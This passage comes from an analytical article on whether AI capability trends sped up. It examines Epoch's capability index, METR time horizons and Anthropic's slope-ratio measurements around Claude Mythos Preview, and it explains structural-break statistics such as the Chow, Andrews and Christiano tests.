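Because this window starts at the end of a lull, 10.8 is probably too high as a long-run rate for non-reasoning models. But they improved quickly from the spring of 2024, months before o1-preview, and METR's old task suite shows a similar pattern. In Epoch AI's copy of those results, the record horizon rose from 8.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still not a reasoning model, had a longer estimated horizon than o1-preview (30 minutes against 22), although the intervals overlap widely.

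Reasoning models may thus explain the jump in late 2024 but not the whole speed-up. Epoch AI says the split stands for several changes over the same few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning late in training, and models wrote out intermediate steps and used more computation to answer each question. Developers could have adopted some of these changes before others, and release dates alone cannot separate their effects.

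### Start dates based on events and calendars

Other organisations also start their trends in 2024, but for different reasons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, starts in late 2024 because reasoning models appeared then. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months for the doubling time of its 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks. AISI also refitted METR's 80% horizons from o1-preview onward and got a doubling time of 4.2 months.

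METR uses calendar years, and so does Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm that applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity. Lyptus's doubling times are 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Start date | Used by | Reason for the date | Rate over an earlier or longer period | Rate since the start date |
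|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | Epoch AI, December 2025 | Best fit in a search | 8.3 ECI points a year before | 15.5 ECI points a year |
| 12 September 2024 | Epoch AI, September 2026 | First reasoning models | 6.4 ECI points a year for non-reasoning models | 14.2 ECI points a year |
| Start of 2024 | METR | Calendar year | Doubling in 196.5 days since 2019 | Doubling in 88.6 days |
| Start of 2024 | Lyptus Research | Calendar year | Doubling in 9.8 months since 2019 | Doubling in 5.7 months |
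| Late 2024 | AISI | First reasoning models | None given | Doubling in 4.7 months |

AISI recalculated the doubling time leaving out one model at a time and got results between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but it kept the start date fixed. AISI gives no rate for the period before late 2024, so its trend describes the recent pace and cannot show that the pace changed in 2024.

An advantage of starting a trend on 1 January is that the date isn't chosen because of a particular model. The analyst still chooses the year, though, and 2024 began near the end of the lull. In the METR and Lyptus comparisons, the longer window also includes the recent data, so the gap between the two rates understates any change that happened.

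An outside event is an independent reason for a start date if analysts would have chosen it without seeing the bend in the ECI curve. The release date of o1-preview did not depend on the curve's shape. But analysts could have credited GPT-4 if the best-fitting break had fallen in March 2023, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet if it had fallen in June 2024. Developers release notable models so often that almost any break date is close to one. Choosing the event after seeing the bend is therefore another forking path, with a few dozen candidate releases instead of 5,000 candidate dates.

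*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts in their judgement about research experiments, fitted separate lines before and after each candidate release date. It found a clear break in one of its two measures on 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out. The best break on the other measure fell on the same date but was not statistically significant. The models in the fit go back to GPT-4, so the search could have picked a date in 2024. Progress may still have changed in 2024, since a search for the largest break can miss a smaller one, but the result shows that the best-fitting release date can depend on what is measured.

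Reasoning models are a more plausible explanation for a speedup than most candidates. They are defined by how they work rather than when they came out, so an analyst can compare them with other models of the same age. The explanation is also testable, because if it is right, progress should have sped up most on tasks with checkable answers and hardly at all where step-by-step reasoning doesn't help. Epoch offered its explanation for WeirdML after seeing the result. Correct predictions would be much stronger evidence if someone wrote them down for a new set of benchmarks before looking at the scores.

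### Could the measures have changed instead?

In August 2026 the researcher Gregory Lewis raised a different possibility: the bend may come from the tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, starts from the equation that Epoch uses to turn benchmark results into a single score:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The number α is the benchmark's discrimination. When it is high, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. Epoch's software estimates C, D and α for all models and benchmarks together, without using release dates.

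Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Lewis argues that these benchmarks may have shifted the meaning of "capability" towards those skills, making newer models seem to improve faster than they would have on the older mix. As evidence, he found that benchmarks released from 2024 onward had on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. He calls this far from conclusive, because the benchmarks may really have become more discriminating and the index may have handled the change correctly. He did not refit the index on subsets of older or newer benchmarks, because with so little data even a real speed-up could go undetected.

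He suggests a similar problem in METR's time horizons, which combine a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones. A longer task is roughly a chain of short steps that must all succeed. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress on single steps would therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks and differed mainly in their scores on the longer ones. In that case, the bends in the ECI and in METR's trend would both come from the tests, so they would not be independent evidence of a speed-up.

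METR's early data are evidence against this as a full explanation. Kwa and colleagues saw the faster 2024 trend before they added the short tasks, so combining short and long tasks can't have caused it. But they had very few models at that point, and their result doesn't address the objection to the ECI.

The straight line on WeirdML is consistent with both Lewis's and Epoch's accounts, so it can't show which is right. Lewis would expect a straight line because a single benchmark has no changing mix of tests. Epoch attributes it to the conditions of the test.

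Lewis's broader objection is that a straight line on these scales has no fixed meaning. The ECI reliably puts models in order, but the distances between them depend on the assumed S-shaped curve. If each ECI point below 129 counted as 1.85 points, the models would stay in the same order but the April 2024 kink would disappear. The choice of scale matters especially for Epoch's two lines, because their slopes come from almost entirely different parts of it. The non-reasoning records run from 126 to 138, and the reasoning records run from 137 to 162.

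Epoch's choice of curve still does not fully explain the bend. Lewis accepts that other reasonable curves would leave the broad picture much the same, and a straight line with cut-offs at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data about as well. To remove the bend, a new scale would have to stretch at just the level that models reached in spring 2024. The objection is a bigger problem for the claim that progress nearly doubled, because that ratio assumes that a one-point gain represents as much improvement at 120 as at 150.

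### A kink or a gradual acceleration

In December 2025, Epoch AI compared the kinked line only with a straight one, and left the comparison with a smoothly accelerating curve for later work. As with the temperature records, a search for a break date returns one even when the trend is a smooth curve.

Refitting the 17 frontier points in Epoch's table reproduces Epoch's slopes and AIC values. A quadratic curve, which accelerates at a constant rate, has an AIC of 46.1 and a BIC of 48.6, better than the single line and a little worse than the kink. The kink's AIC lead of 2.5 is small for a model whose break date came from a search, so these data don't show whether the change was sudden.

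Another possibility is that reasoning took over from base models as the main source of progress. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fits METR's data with two S-shaped curves, one for the capability of the base models and one for reasoning. The base curve is steepest on 21 November 2024, shortly after o1-preview came out, and reasoning then drives most of the growth. On this account, the 2024 change was real but temporary, and the paper forecasts a plateau in the near future. The curves were assessed by how well they fit the data used to produce them, which is weak support for that forecast.

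Improvement in ECI records did not slow in the following months. In Epoch AI's data, accessed on 1 September 2026, a line through the nine reasoning-model records up to December 2025 rises by 13.1 points a year. Adding the four records from 2026 raises the slope to 14.2. The December 2025 estimate of 15.5 is not directly comparable, because it used an earlier edition of the scores and a line that started in April 2024.

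The new records also allow a test of the December 2025 fits on data that did not exist when Epoch made them. Claude Fable 5 set the last record in the table on 9 June 2026, with a score of 162.5 and a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Extended to that date, the fits to the 17 earlier points give these forecasts:

| Curve fitted to data up to December 2025 | Forecast for 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | 156.9 |
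| Two lines with a kink in April 2024 | 162.9 |
| Quadratic curve | 163.4 |

Epoch revised some scores between the two editions, but the leading models' scores changed by only about a point, too little to explain why the single line underpredicts them. The line was already about three points too low in November 2025, and the gap had grown by June. This gap is better evidence for a faster pace than any statistic from the original search, because the 2026 models were not used to choose the break date.

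The forecasts from the kink and the quadratic are both within a point of the result, so the new data do not distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. Data from June 2028 would, because the two forecasts are about ten points apart by then.

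## What happened to the trend lines after Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced a test for acceleration, the slope ratio, which divides the pace of progress after a chosen date by the pace before it. Such a test was useful to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models need stronger safeguards, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, for instance by doubling the pace of progress.

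Anthropic already knew that the new model was far ahead of its predecessors when it published its first slope ratio, so it fitted this trend after a surprise. The trend can now be checked against seven months of later models.

### Where 1.86 and 4.3 come from

Anthropic computed the ratio on the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index (the ECI). It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and benchmarks link the AECI to the public ECI, so scores on the two can't be compared directly.

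Anthropic used only its own models for the trend. It took each model's best-scoring configuration, applied the frontier rule and fitted two straight lines, much as Epoch had done. It fitted the lines three times, once with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

Placing the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gives the lowest ratio, with the slope rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. Placing it at Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, gives the highest, with the slope rising from 15.7 to 67.4. The early slopes are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference between the ratios comes from the late slopes.

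With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only later model, so the second line passes exactly through its score, whatever that is, and there is no other model to check the fit against. The two releases are only 61 days apart, so an error of 4 points in one score changes the slope between them by about 24 points a year, which is more than the old trend's entire slope. Errors of nearly that size are plausible. Epoch's interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3 points either side of the estimate, and Anthropic calls the error bars for Mythos Preview "quite large", because few benchmarks were hard enough to pin down its score. If the true trend had been perfectly straight, a score only 2.3 points too high would have produced a ratio of 1.86 at this breakpoint.

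The slope also depends on the announcement date. A slope of 67.4 points a year over 61 days is a rise of 11.3 points. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score a month later, the slope would have been about 45, and a month earlier it would have been above 130. Anthropic had been using an early version internally since 24 February, so the date on the chart partly reflects when it chose to announce the model.

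A break at Opus 4.5 gives a more reliable late line, because the line then covers 134 days and is constrained by a second model. The same 4-point error would still move its slope by roughly 10 points a year, and a drop from 28.8 to 18.8 would cut the ratio from 1.86 to about 1.2.

### What Anthropic did to guard against a false alarm

Anthropic published the range of ratios from three breakpoints, rather than 4.3 alone, so readers could see how much the ratio depended on the choice of breakpoint. It also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models in turn to check whether the ratio held. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the trend would continue with future models.

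The most useful check was a walk-forward analysis, in which Anthropic refitted the whole index at each earlier release date using only the data available at the time. This matters because the method looks for bends at the end of a line, and if every new model had looked like a break on its first day, a break at Mythos Preview would mean little. But Anthropic did not report the ratios it found at the earlier dates, so outsiders can't judge how unusual Mythos Preview was. The history is also short, with only eight frontier models before Mythos Preview.

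The card is not quite consistent about the effect of removing data. Anthropic says in its description of the method that the experiments confirmed the "relative stability" of the ratio, but says in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly across its stress tests. Both can be true if the bend was always upward and only its size varied, which would support the claim that something changed but not any particular ratio. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable set could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

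Anthropic also uses the ratio only as a screening test. If the ratio shows no acceleration, AI can't be speeding up the company's progress much, and if it does, Anthropic investigates the cause. A lenient test is sensible for this purpose because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. But the ratio is misleading if readers take it as an estimate of the new pace.

### The dispute over the public index

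Some readers extended the new trend line. One forecaster considered a scenario in which progress sped up about threefold, near the middle of Anthropic's range, cutting the doubling time of METR's 50% time horizon from three months to one. The forecaster converted the AECI gain into doublings and estimated a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. Seven more doublings by the end of 2026 would take the frontier past 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The forecaster did not think this was likely and thought the jump was probably an outlier.

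The first step's estimate of 87 hours already looks too high. Globaia, a group that publishes charts of global trends, puts METR's measured frontier in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours. The true figure could be higher, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Still, the 87-hour estimate assumed that each AECI point corresponded to as many doublings as before, just when the AECI had departed from its trend.

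The writer Ramez Naam and the AI critic Gary Marcus objected, by contrast, that Mythos Preview was close to trend on the public index. Naam had used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale. The conversion was rough, and its score for at least one older model, Claude 3 Opus, did not match the published one.

Epoch's own figures partly support the objection. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, Opus 4.6 scores 156 on the public index, and a model that OpenAI released on 5 March 2026 scores 160. Epoch's trend line since September 2024 stood at about 160 in early April. On the chart in Anthropic's card, Mythos Preview is about 8 points above Opus 4.6. If the gap were the same on the public index, Mythos Preview would have scored about 164, some 4 points above the line. But Claude Fable 5, from the next generation, scored only 162.5 two months later. Anthropic explains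 that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model in two configurations, and that Fable 5 has safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards may have lowered its score. Even so, the estimate of 164 for Mythos Preview was probably too high.

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier Anthropic models, while its critics compared it with the whole field. Both claims can be right, because a company that had been trailing can make a large leap by its own standards and land close to the general trend.

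### The next models and the old line

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview. In its system card, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and measured how far above it the two new models were. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the normal scatter. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above, which is about five months of progress at the old rate.

The old rate had also changed, to 13.6 points a year from the 15.7 that the first card gave for the period up to the same model. If the two lines have to meet at Opus 4.6, a model 5.8 points above the old trend after 61 days implies a late slope of about 48 points a year, and a ratio of 3.6. The largest ratio had therefore dropped from 4.3 to 3.6 in nine days only because Anthropic's fit had changed, since no new frontier model had come out in between.

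In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi took the result as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger. On that reading, Anthropic had added a bigger class of model, and the Opus class continued as before. April would then be a jump, because a company can add a bigger class only occasionally.

Claude Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May and was again on the old trend. Anthropic (2026) concluded that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. The frontier rule excludes both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 from the slope ratio, so they did not change the measured acceleration even though both fit the old trend. They are also not a clean test of whether the trend has a kink, because Anthropic built Opus 4.7 largely before anyone could have learned much from Mythos Preview, and a smaller class of models can stay on the old trend while the largest models rise above it.

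The run of models on the old trend line ended in July with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic placed above that line, though it saw no further change in slope. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, but its skill at AI research was comparable to that of Mythos 5. An Opus-class model had come close to the larger class within about four months of the April announcement. Mythos 5.1 then landed on the trend that Anthropic had seen since Mythos Preview. If the April score had been mostly luck, Anthropic's next top models should have fallen back towards the old line, but they did not.

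By autumn, Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had settled well below 4.3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated it at 1.5 times or more in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### METR's assessment

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined its internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Globaia reports that METR fitted the AECI scores of released and internal models and found that they had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

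These slopes nearly match the 15.5 and 28.8 that Anthropic found in April with the break at Opus 4.5. The estimates share most of their older data, including Mythos Preview, so they are not independent. Still, adding the later models could have lowered the second slope, and it barely changed. The steepest line from April held up badly against the same later models.

| Account of Mythos Preview | Expected gap above the old line at the end of October 2026 |
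|---|---|
| Outlier, with later models back on the old line | 0 points |
| Jump of 5.8 points, then the old pace | 6 points |
| Kink at Opus 4.5, then 28.8 points a year | 12 points |
| Kink at Opus 4.6, then 67.4 points a year | 38 points |

METR's two slopes imply a gap of about 14 points after a year, close to the kink at Opus 4.5.

A ratio of 1.9 doesn't by itself rule out a single jump, because a jump inside a short window also makes the fitted line steeper. With evenly spaced releases over one year and a jump of 5.8 points halfway through, the fitted slope rises from 15 points a year to between 21 and 24, depending on whether the two lines have to meet. The resulting ratio of 1.4 to 1.6 reaches the lower end of METR's interval.

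The total gain is harder to explain with a single jump. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. At the old rate, two years of progress is about 30 points, 15 more than one year would bring. The April jump accounts for 5.8 of those extra points, so a second jump or a faster pace must account for the other nine or so.

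Much of this evidence comes from models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, these internal models contradict the view that progress jumped at Mythos Preview without changing its rate, which one could still argue from public models alone. The internal models also account for most of the difference between the Haiku card's ratio of 1.7 and METR's 1.9.

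A trend fit that includes internal models is sound only if it uses the same kind of date for every model. A model that Anthropic has not released has no release date, so it must be plotted at an earlier stage, such as the end of its training. If the older models are plotted by public release date, the newest points sit too far to the left and the line becomes steeper at its end. Mythos Preview was in internal use six weeks before its announcement, which corresponds to 3.3 points at a rate of 29 points a year.

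METR based its broader conclusion on more than the fitted line. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That baseline period begins at about the time Epoch's index starts rising faster, so METR is describing a second speed-up on top of the first.

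Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In his reply, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

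Caution about the trend may also have had a downside. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's August report that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Doubting the new slope was reasonable in April, but by July it could delay a warning that the policy was meant to give early.

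### Jump, kink or outlier

Anthropic's later top models stayed above the old trend line, and by July an Opus-class model was above it too. This makes it unlikely that Claude Mythos Preview was a pure outlier.

In May, the data fitted a jump better than a kink (a lasting change of pace), with one model far above the trend line and two later ones back on it. By November, a kink fitted better, with a ratio closer to 2 than to 4. The change of pace may have begun before Mythos Preview, since METR's faster period starts in October 2025. Mythos Preview in April could then have been a step up to a larger class of model during a period of faster growth. Anthropic attributed the April gains to human research, while METR thinks that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October.

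Forecasters still draw very different conclusions from the same fit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fed METR's finding into its model on 10 November. All six authors now expect that in 2027 an AI will match the best human researchers at an AI company and be able to do all the coding, though they call the analysis highly preliminary. *Scheme*, also cited by Globaia, replies that the data are consistent with both a one-time gain and a process in which each gain speeds up the next. If one larger training run produced the leap and the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, *Scheme* puts superintelligence around 2030 rather than 2027.

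### One company's frontier

All these slopes cover only Anthropic's models. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

METR offers two readings of the lower figure, 1.4. If Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, part of its fast progress was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, those models' scores overstated the earlier frontier's real ability, and 1.4 is too low.

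Public scores partly support the first reading. Anthropic's best model trailed a rival by three points in November 2025 and by four in March 2026, before Fable 5 took the record in June. A company that closes a gap of three or four points in a few months will show a steep trend line even if the field as a whole moves at its usual speed. The public scale differs from the AECI, so these points can't be subtracted directly from the 5.8 in Anthropic's card, but they are similar in size. It is much harder to tell from outside whether rivals tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

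The restriction is defensible for Anthropic's purpose, which is to learn whether AI is speeding up its own research. Progress at OpenAI or Google is little evidence of that, and Anthropic's internal benchmarks cover its own models far better than anyone else's. But neither 1.9 nor either of the April ratios is suitable for measuring how fast AI as a whole is improving. Anthropic's launch schedule and its decision to build a larger class of model affect a line through eight or ten of its releases much more than they would affect a line through the whole field.

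In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on the public index to 174, according to Globaia. Epoch's trend line for the period since September 2024, extended to that month, reaches only about 168. Some of the gap may come from a change of scale, because Epoch refits the index as it adds models and benchmarks. The newer edition puts GPT-4 at 122 instead of about 126.

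## How can a test allow for a break date found by searching?

The standard test for a change in a trend goes back to the economist Gregory Chow in 1960, and it is valid only if the analyst picks the break date without looking at the data. The analyst fits a single line to the whole period, then a second model that may change at the chosen date, and compares their sums of squared residuals, RSS₁ and RSS₂:

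F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / q] / [RSS₂ / (n − k)]

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of coefficients in the second model, and q is the number of those coefficients that are not in the single line. F is large when the extra coefficients remove a lot of error relative to the remaining scatter. For a kink in a series of 17 points, q is 1 and k is 3. If the trend is straight and the errors are independent and normally distributed, F exceeds 4.6 in 5% of cases, so 4.6 is the cutoff for a test at the 5% level.

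When an analyst tries many break dates and keeps the best one, the result is the largest of many F values. The largest exceeds the cutoff of 4.6 far more often than the F value for any single date does. The analyst can still search for the date, but the test needs a higher cutoff.

### A higher cutoff

The economist Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to use the largest statistic over all candidate dates, according to Casini and Perron's survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018). It was hard to work out how large that statistic gets by chance. The usual theory doesn't apply, because if there is no break, there is no break date to estimate.

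The statistician Robert Davies found a way round this in papers of 1977 and 1987. He treated the test statistic as a curve plotted against the candidate date. The curve can exceed the cutoff only if it starts above it at the earliest date or rises through it later. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most the chance of starting above the cutoff plus the expected number of upward crossings.

Donald Andrews solved the problem for a wide class of models in 1993. His method is known as the supremum test, after the mathematical term for the largest value. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, published corrected cutoffs from 100,000 simulations, ten times as many as before. The old ones for eight changing coefficients had been too low, so that a test meant to give 5% false alarms gave 8.4%. These are the corrected cutoffs for one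 changing coefficient:

| Part of the sample searched | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 2.69 | 3.79 | 6.63 |
| Middle 20% | 4.99 | 6.40 | 9.81 |
| Middle 50% | 6.35 | 7.87 | 11.28 |
| Middle 70% | 7.12 | 8.68 | 12.16 |
| Middle 80% | 7.58 | 9.11 | 12.59 |
| Middle 90% | 8.13 | 9.71 | 13.17 |

Most of the increase in the cutoff comes while the search range is still narrow. Searching the middle fifth of the sample raises the 5% cutoff from 3.79 to 6.40. Widening the search from the middle 80% to the middle 90% adds only 0.6, because neighbouring dates split the data in almost the same way. Allowing two coefficients to change instead of one, such as the level and the slope, raises the 5% cutoff for the middle 80% from 9.11 to 12.17.

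The table doesn't cover a search of the full sample because a break needs data on both sides. Near either end, one of the lines is fitted to only one or two points, so a small change in them can shift it a lot. In Andrews's theory, the cutoff also grows without limit as the search approaches the ends. Analysts therefore exclude a fixed share of the data at each end from the search, usually 10% or 15%, which they call trimming. As a result, the test cannot find a break at the newest model, which is the one people usually ask about.

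### The Great Crash and the oil shock

Economists learned how much this matters in a dispute over recessions. A shock permanently shifts the level of a series that has a unit root, but its effect fades if the series is stationary around a trend. In a survey of the field, Stock recalls that Nelson and Plosser could not reject a unit root in 13 of 14 long US series.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, repeated such tests but allowed the trend to change once, either at the crash of 1929 or at the oil price shock of 1973. He then rejected the unit root for most of the series. On his account, those two events changed the trend, and nearly all other shocks had only temporary effects. He treated both dates as known when calculating his cutoffs. Few people would call the dates arbitrary, but economists knew about them partly because they had seen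 what output did afterwards.

In the working paper *Searching for a Break in GNP* (1988; journal version 1992), Christiano measured how choosing a break date after seeing the data affects the test. He fitted two models without a break to quarterly US output from 1948 to 1987. In one, output returns to a straight trend after a shock, and in the other, shocks have permanent effects. He used each model to generate 1,000 artificial histories, drawing at random from the model's errors on the real data. He then tested every history for a change in level and slope at every possible date.

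| How the analyst picks the break date | 5% cutoff for F if output returns to trend | 5% cutoff for F if shocks are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, using the standard F table | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| In advance, mid-sample, using simulation | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Best date in 1973–1978 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Best date in the 1970s | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Best date in the whole period | 10.2 | 12.7 |

The largest F in the real data was 6.14, for a break at the start of 1950. By the standard table, its p-value is 0.3%. In the simulated histories, which contain no break, the largest F reached 6.14 in over 40% of cases under one model and about 70% under the other. An analyst who searched the whole period and used the standard 5% cutoff would have reported a break in at least 98% of the simulated histories.

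Part of the increase would occur even without searching. Output in one quarter resembles output in the previous one, so 158 quarters hold less information than 158 independent observations. This alone raises the cutoff for a date fixed in advance from 3.1 to at least 5.5.

Christiano also saw that analysts who don't search for a break date themselves may be relying on someone else's search. For a break in 1973, the F-statistic was 3.17, which the standard table converts to a p-value of 4.5%. If the analyst had considered only the years of the oil shock, the true p-value was between 40% and 60%. If someone else had suggested 1973 after looking at the whole decade, it was even higher. An analyst who tests AI data for a break in 2024 because others have already reported one is in the same position.

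Perron's conclusions held up in part. For postwar output, Christiano found that the evidence against a unit root weakened from the 10% significance level to between 15% and 30%. Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash*, reanalyzed Perron's data and estimated the break date separately for each series. Many of his rejections of a unit root became weaker, but several became stronger, including those for industrial production and for nominal and real output. FORRT's *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, part of a database of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses*, searched for breaks in seven countries' output and could not reject a unit root in five of them, including the United States.

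The higher cutoff removed the breaks that had depended on choosing a convenient date, but some of the larger ones remained.

### Epoch's kink against the higher cutoff

Epoch AI found its April 2024 kink by searching but published no test that allows for the search. The rough calculation below uses Epoch's published figures but is not Epoch's own result.

The AIC of the single line was 48.8 and that of the kinked line 43.6. AIC charges two points per parameter, and the kinked line has two more parameters, so the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures the improvement in fit before any penalty, is

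48.8 − 43.6 + 4 = 9.2

This statistic equals n × ln(RSS₁/RSS₂). With 17 points, RSS₁ was therefore about 1.72 times RSS₂, and F for one added slope is 14 × 0.72, or about 10. If the date had been fixed in advance, the cutoff would be 4.6 and an F of 10 would have a p-value of about 0.7%, which would be strong evidence.

Epoch searched the middle 80% of the dates, for which Andrews gives a 5% cutoff of 9.11. His table serves several versions of the statistic, which become equivalent in large samples. With 17 points they still differ a good deal:

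| Version of the statistic | Formula | Value for Epoch's kink | Result against Andrews's cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier | n × (1 − RSS₂/RSS₁) | 7.1 | Not significant even at 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | n × ln(RSS₁/RSS₂) | 9.2 | Barely significant at 5% |
| F | (n − 3) × (RSS₁/RSS₂ − 1) | 10.0 | Significant at 5% |
| Wald | n × (RSS₁/RSS₂ − 1) | 12.2 | Significant at 5%, almost at 1% |

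All four rows use the same data and the same kink, so the sample is too small for the table to settle the matter. The low value from the Lagrange multiplier version isn't necessarily the most trustworthy, since Casini and Perron cite simulations in which that test's power falls towards zero as the break gets larger.

The table is also meant for a different kind of model. Doornik (2022) notes in *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility* that the usual derivation rules out regressors that trend, and the date in a trend line is such a regressor. When a line bends without jumping, the statistic also changes more smoothly from one candidate date to the next than in Andrews's model, so the search amounts to fewer independent tests.

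For independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, there is a bound that avoids both problems. It follows the same reasoning as Davies's and rests on geometry that the statistician Harold Hotelling worked out in 1939:

p ≤ p₀ + (L/π) × (RSS₂/RSS₁)^((n − 4)/2)

Here p₀ is the p-value for a date fixed in advance, and L measures how much the candidate kinks differ from one another. Each candidate date gives a bend pattern across the 17 points. If we subtract the straight-line part of that pattern and treat what is left as an arrow, the arrow turns as the candidate date moves, and L is the total angle it turns through. With one candidate date, L is zero and the formula gives p₀. For Epoch's release dates and search range, L is about 3.6 radians, a little over half a full turn. The bound is then 0.007 + 0.034, or about 4%.

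The search therefore raises the p-value from 0.7% to at most about 4%. The increase is no more than about sixfold, even with 5,000 dates tried, because nearly all of the dates give almost the same test as others. The 5% cutoff for F rises from 4.6 to about 9.4, which Epoch's F of 10 only just exceeds.

The same bound shows how lenient the two information criteria are. The kinked line scores better on AIC whenever the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 4, and on BIC whenever it exceeds 5.7. If the trend were perfectly straight, a search like Epoch's could still find a kinked line that scores better on AIC in up to 32% of data sets and on BIC in up to 17%. Epoch's kink cleared both thresholds comfortably, but barely clearing either one would have been weak evidence of a kink.

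OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. An analyst who had named that date in advance as the break could have used the ordinary cutoff. The kink there has an F of about 7 and fits worse than the one in April, but its p-value would be about 2%, which is better evidence than the searched result. Nobody seems to have put that date on record before the scores existed.

A borderline result isn't evidence that the pace stayed the same. If the pace rose by 7 points a year in April 2024, as Epoch's fit implies, a test with a cutoff of 9.4 would detect the change only a little more than half the time.

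### Why these data call for simulation

The 4% figure assumes errors of equal size, but the earlier residuals are larger. In a refit of Epoch's table, the five records from before 2024 are typically 4.6 points from the kinked line, compared with 1.6 points for the twelve later ones. The five early records account for almost four fifths of the remaining squared error.

This distorts the test in opposite directions depending on the break date. At a break in April 2024, the five early records carry about 14% of the weight in the estimate of the kink, so the pooled scatter overstates the uncertainty. At a break in March 2022, they carry about 85%, so chance kinks at such early dates will be larger than the formula allows for. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, report that Andrews's cutoffs perform poorly when the scatter is uneven or the explanatory variables are highly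 persistent, meaning they change slowly from one observation to the next.

Successive errors are probably related as well. Models released in the same months are tested on the same benchmarks, so a benchmark that overstates one model's ability tends to overstate the others'. In the refit, neighbouring residuals have a correlation of about 0.3, but 17 points are too few to estimate it precisely.

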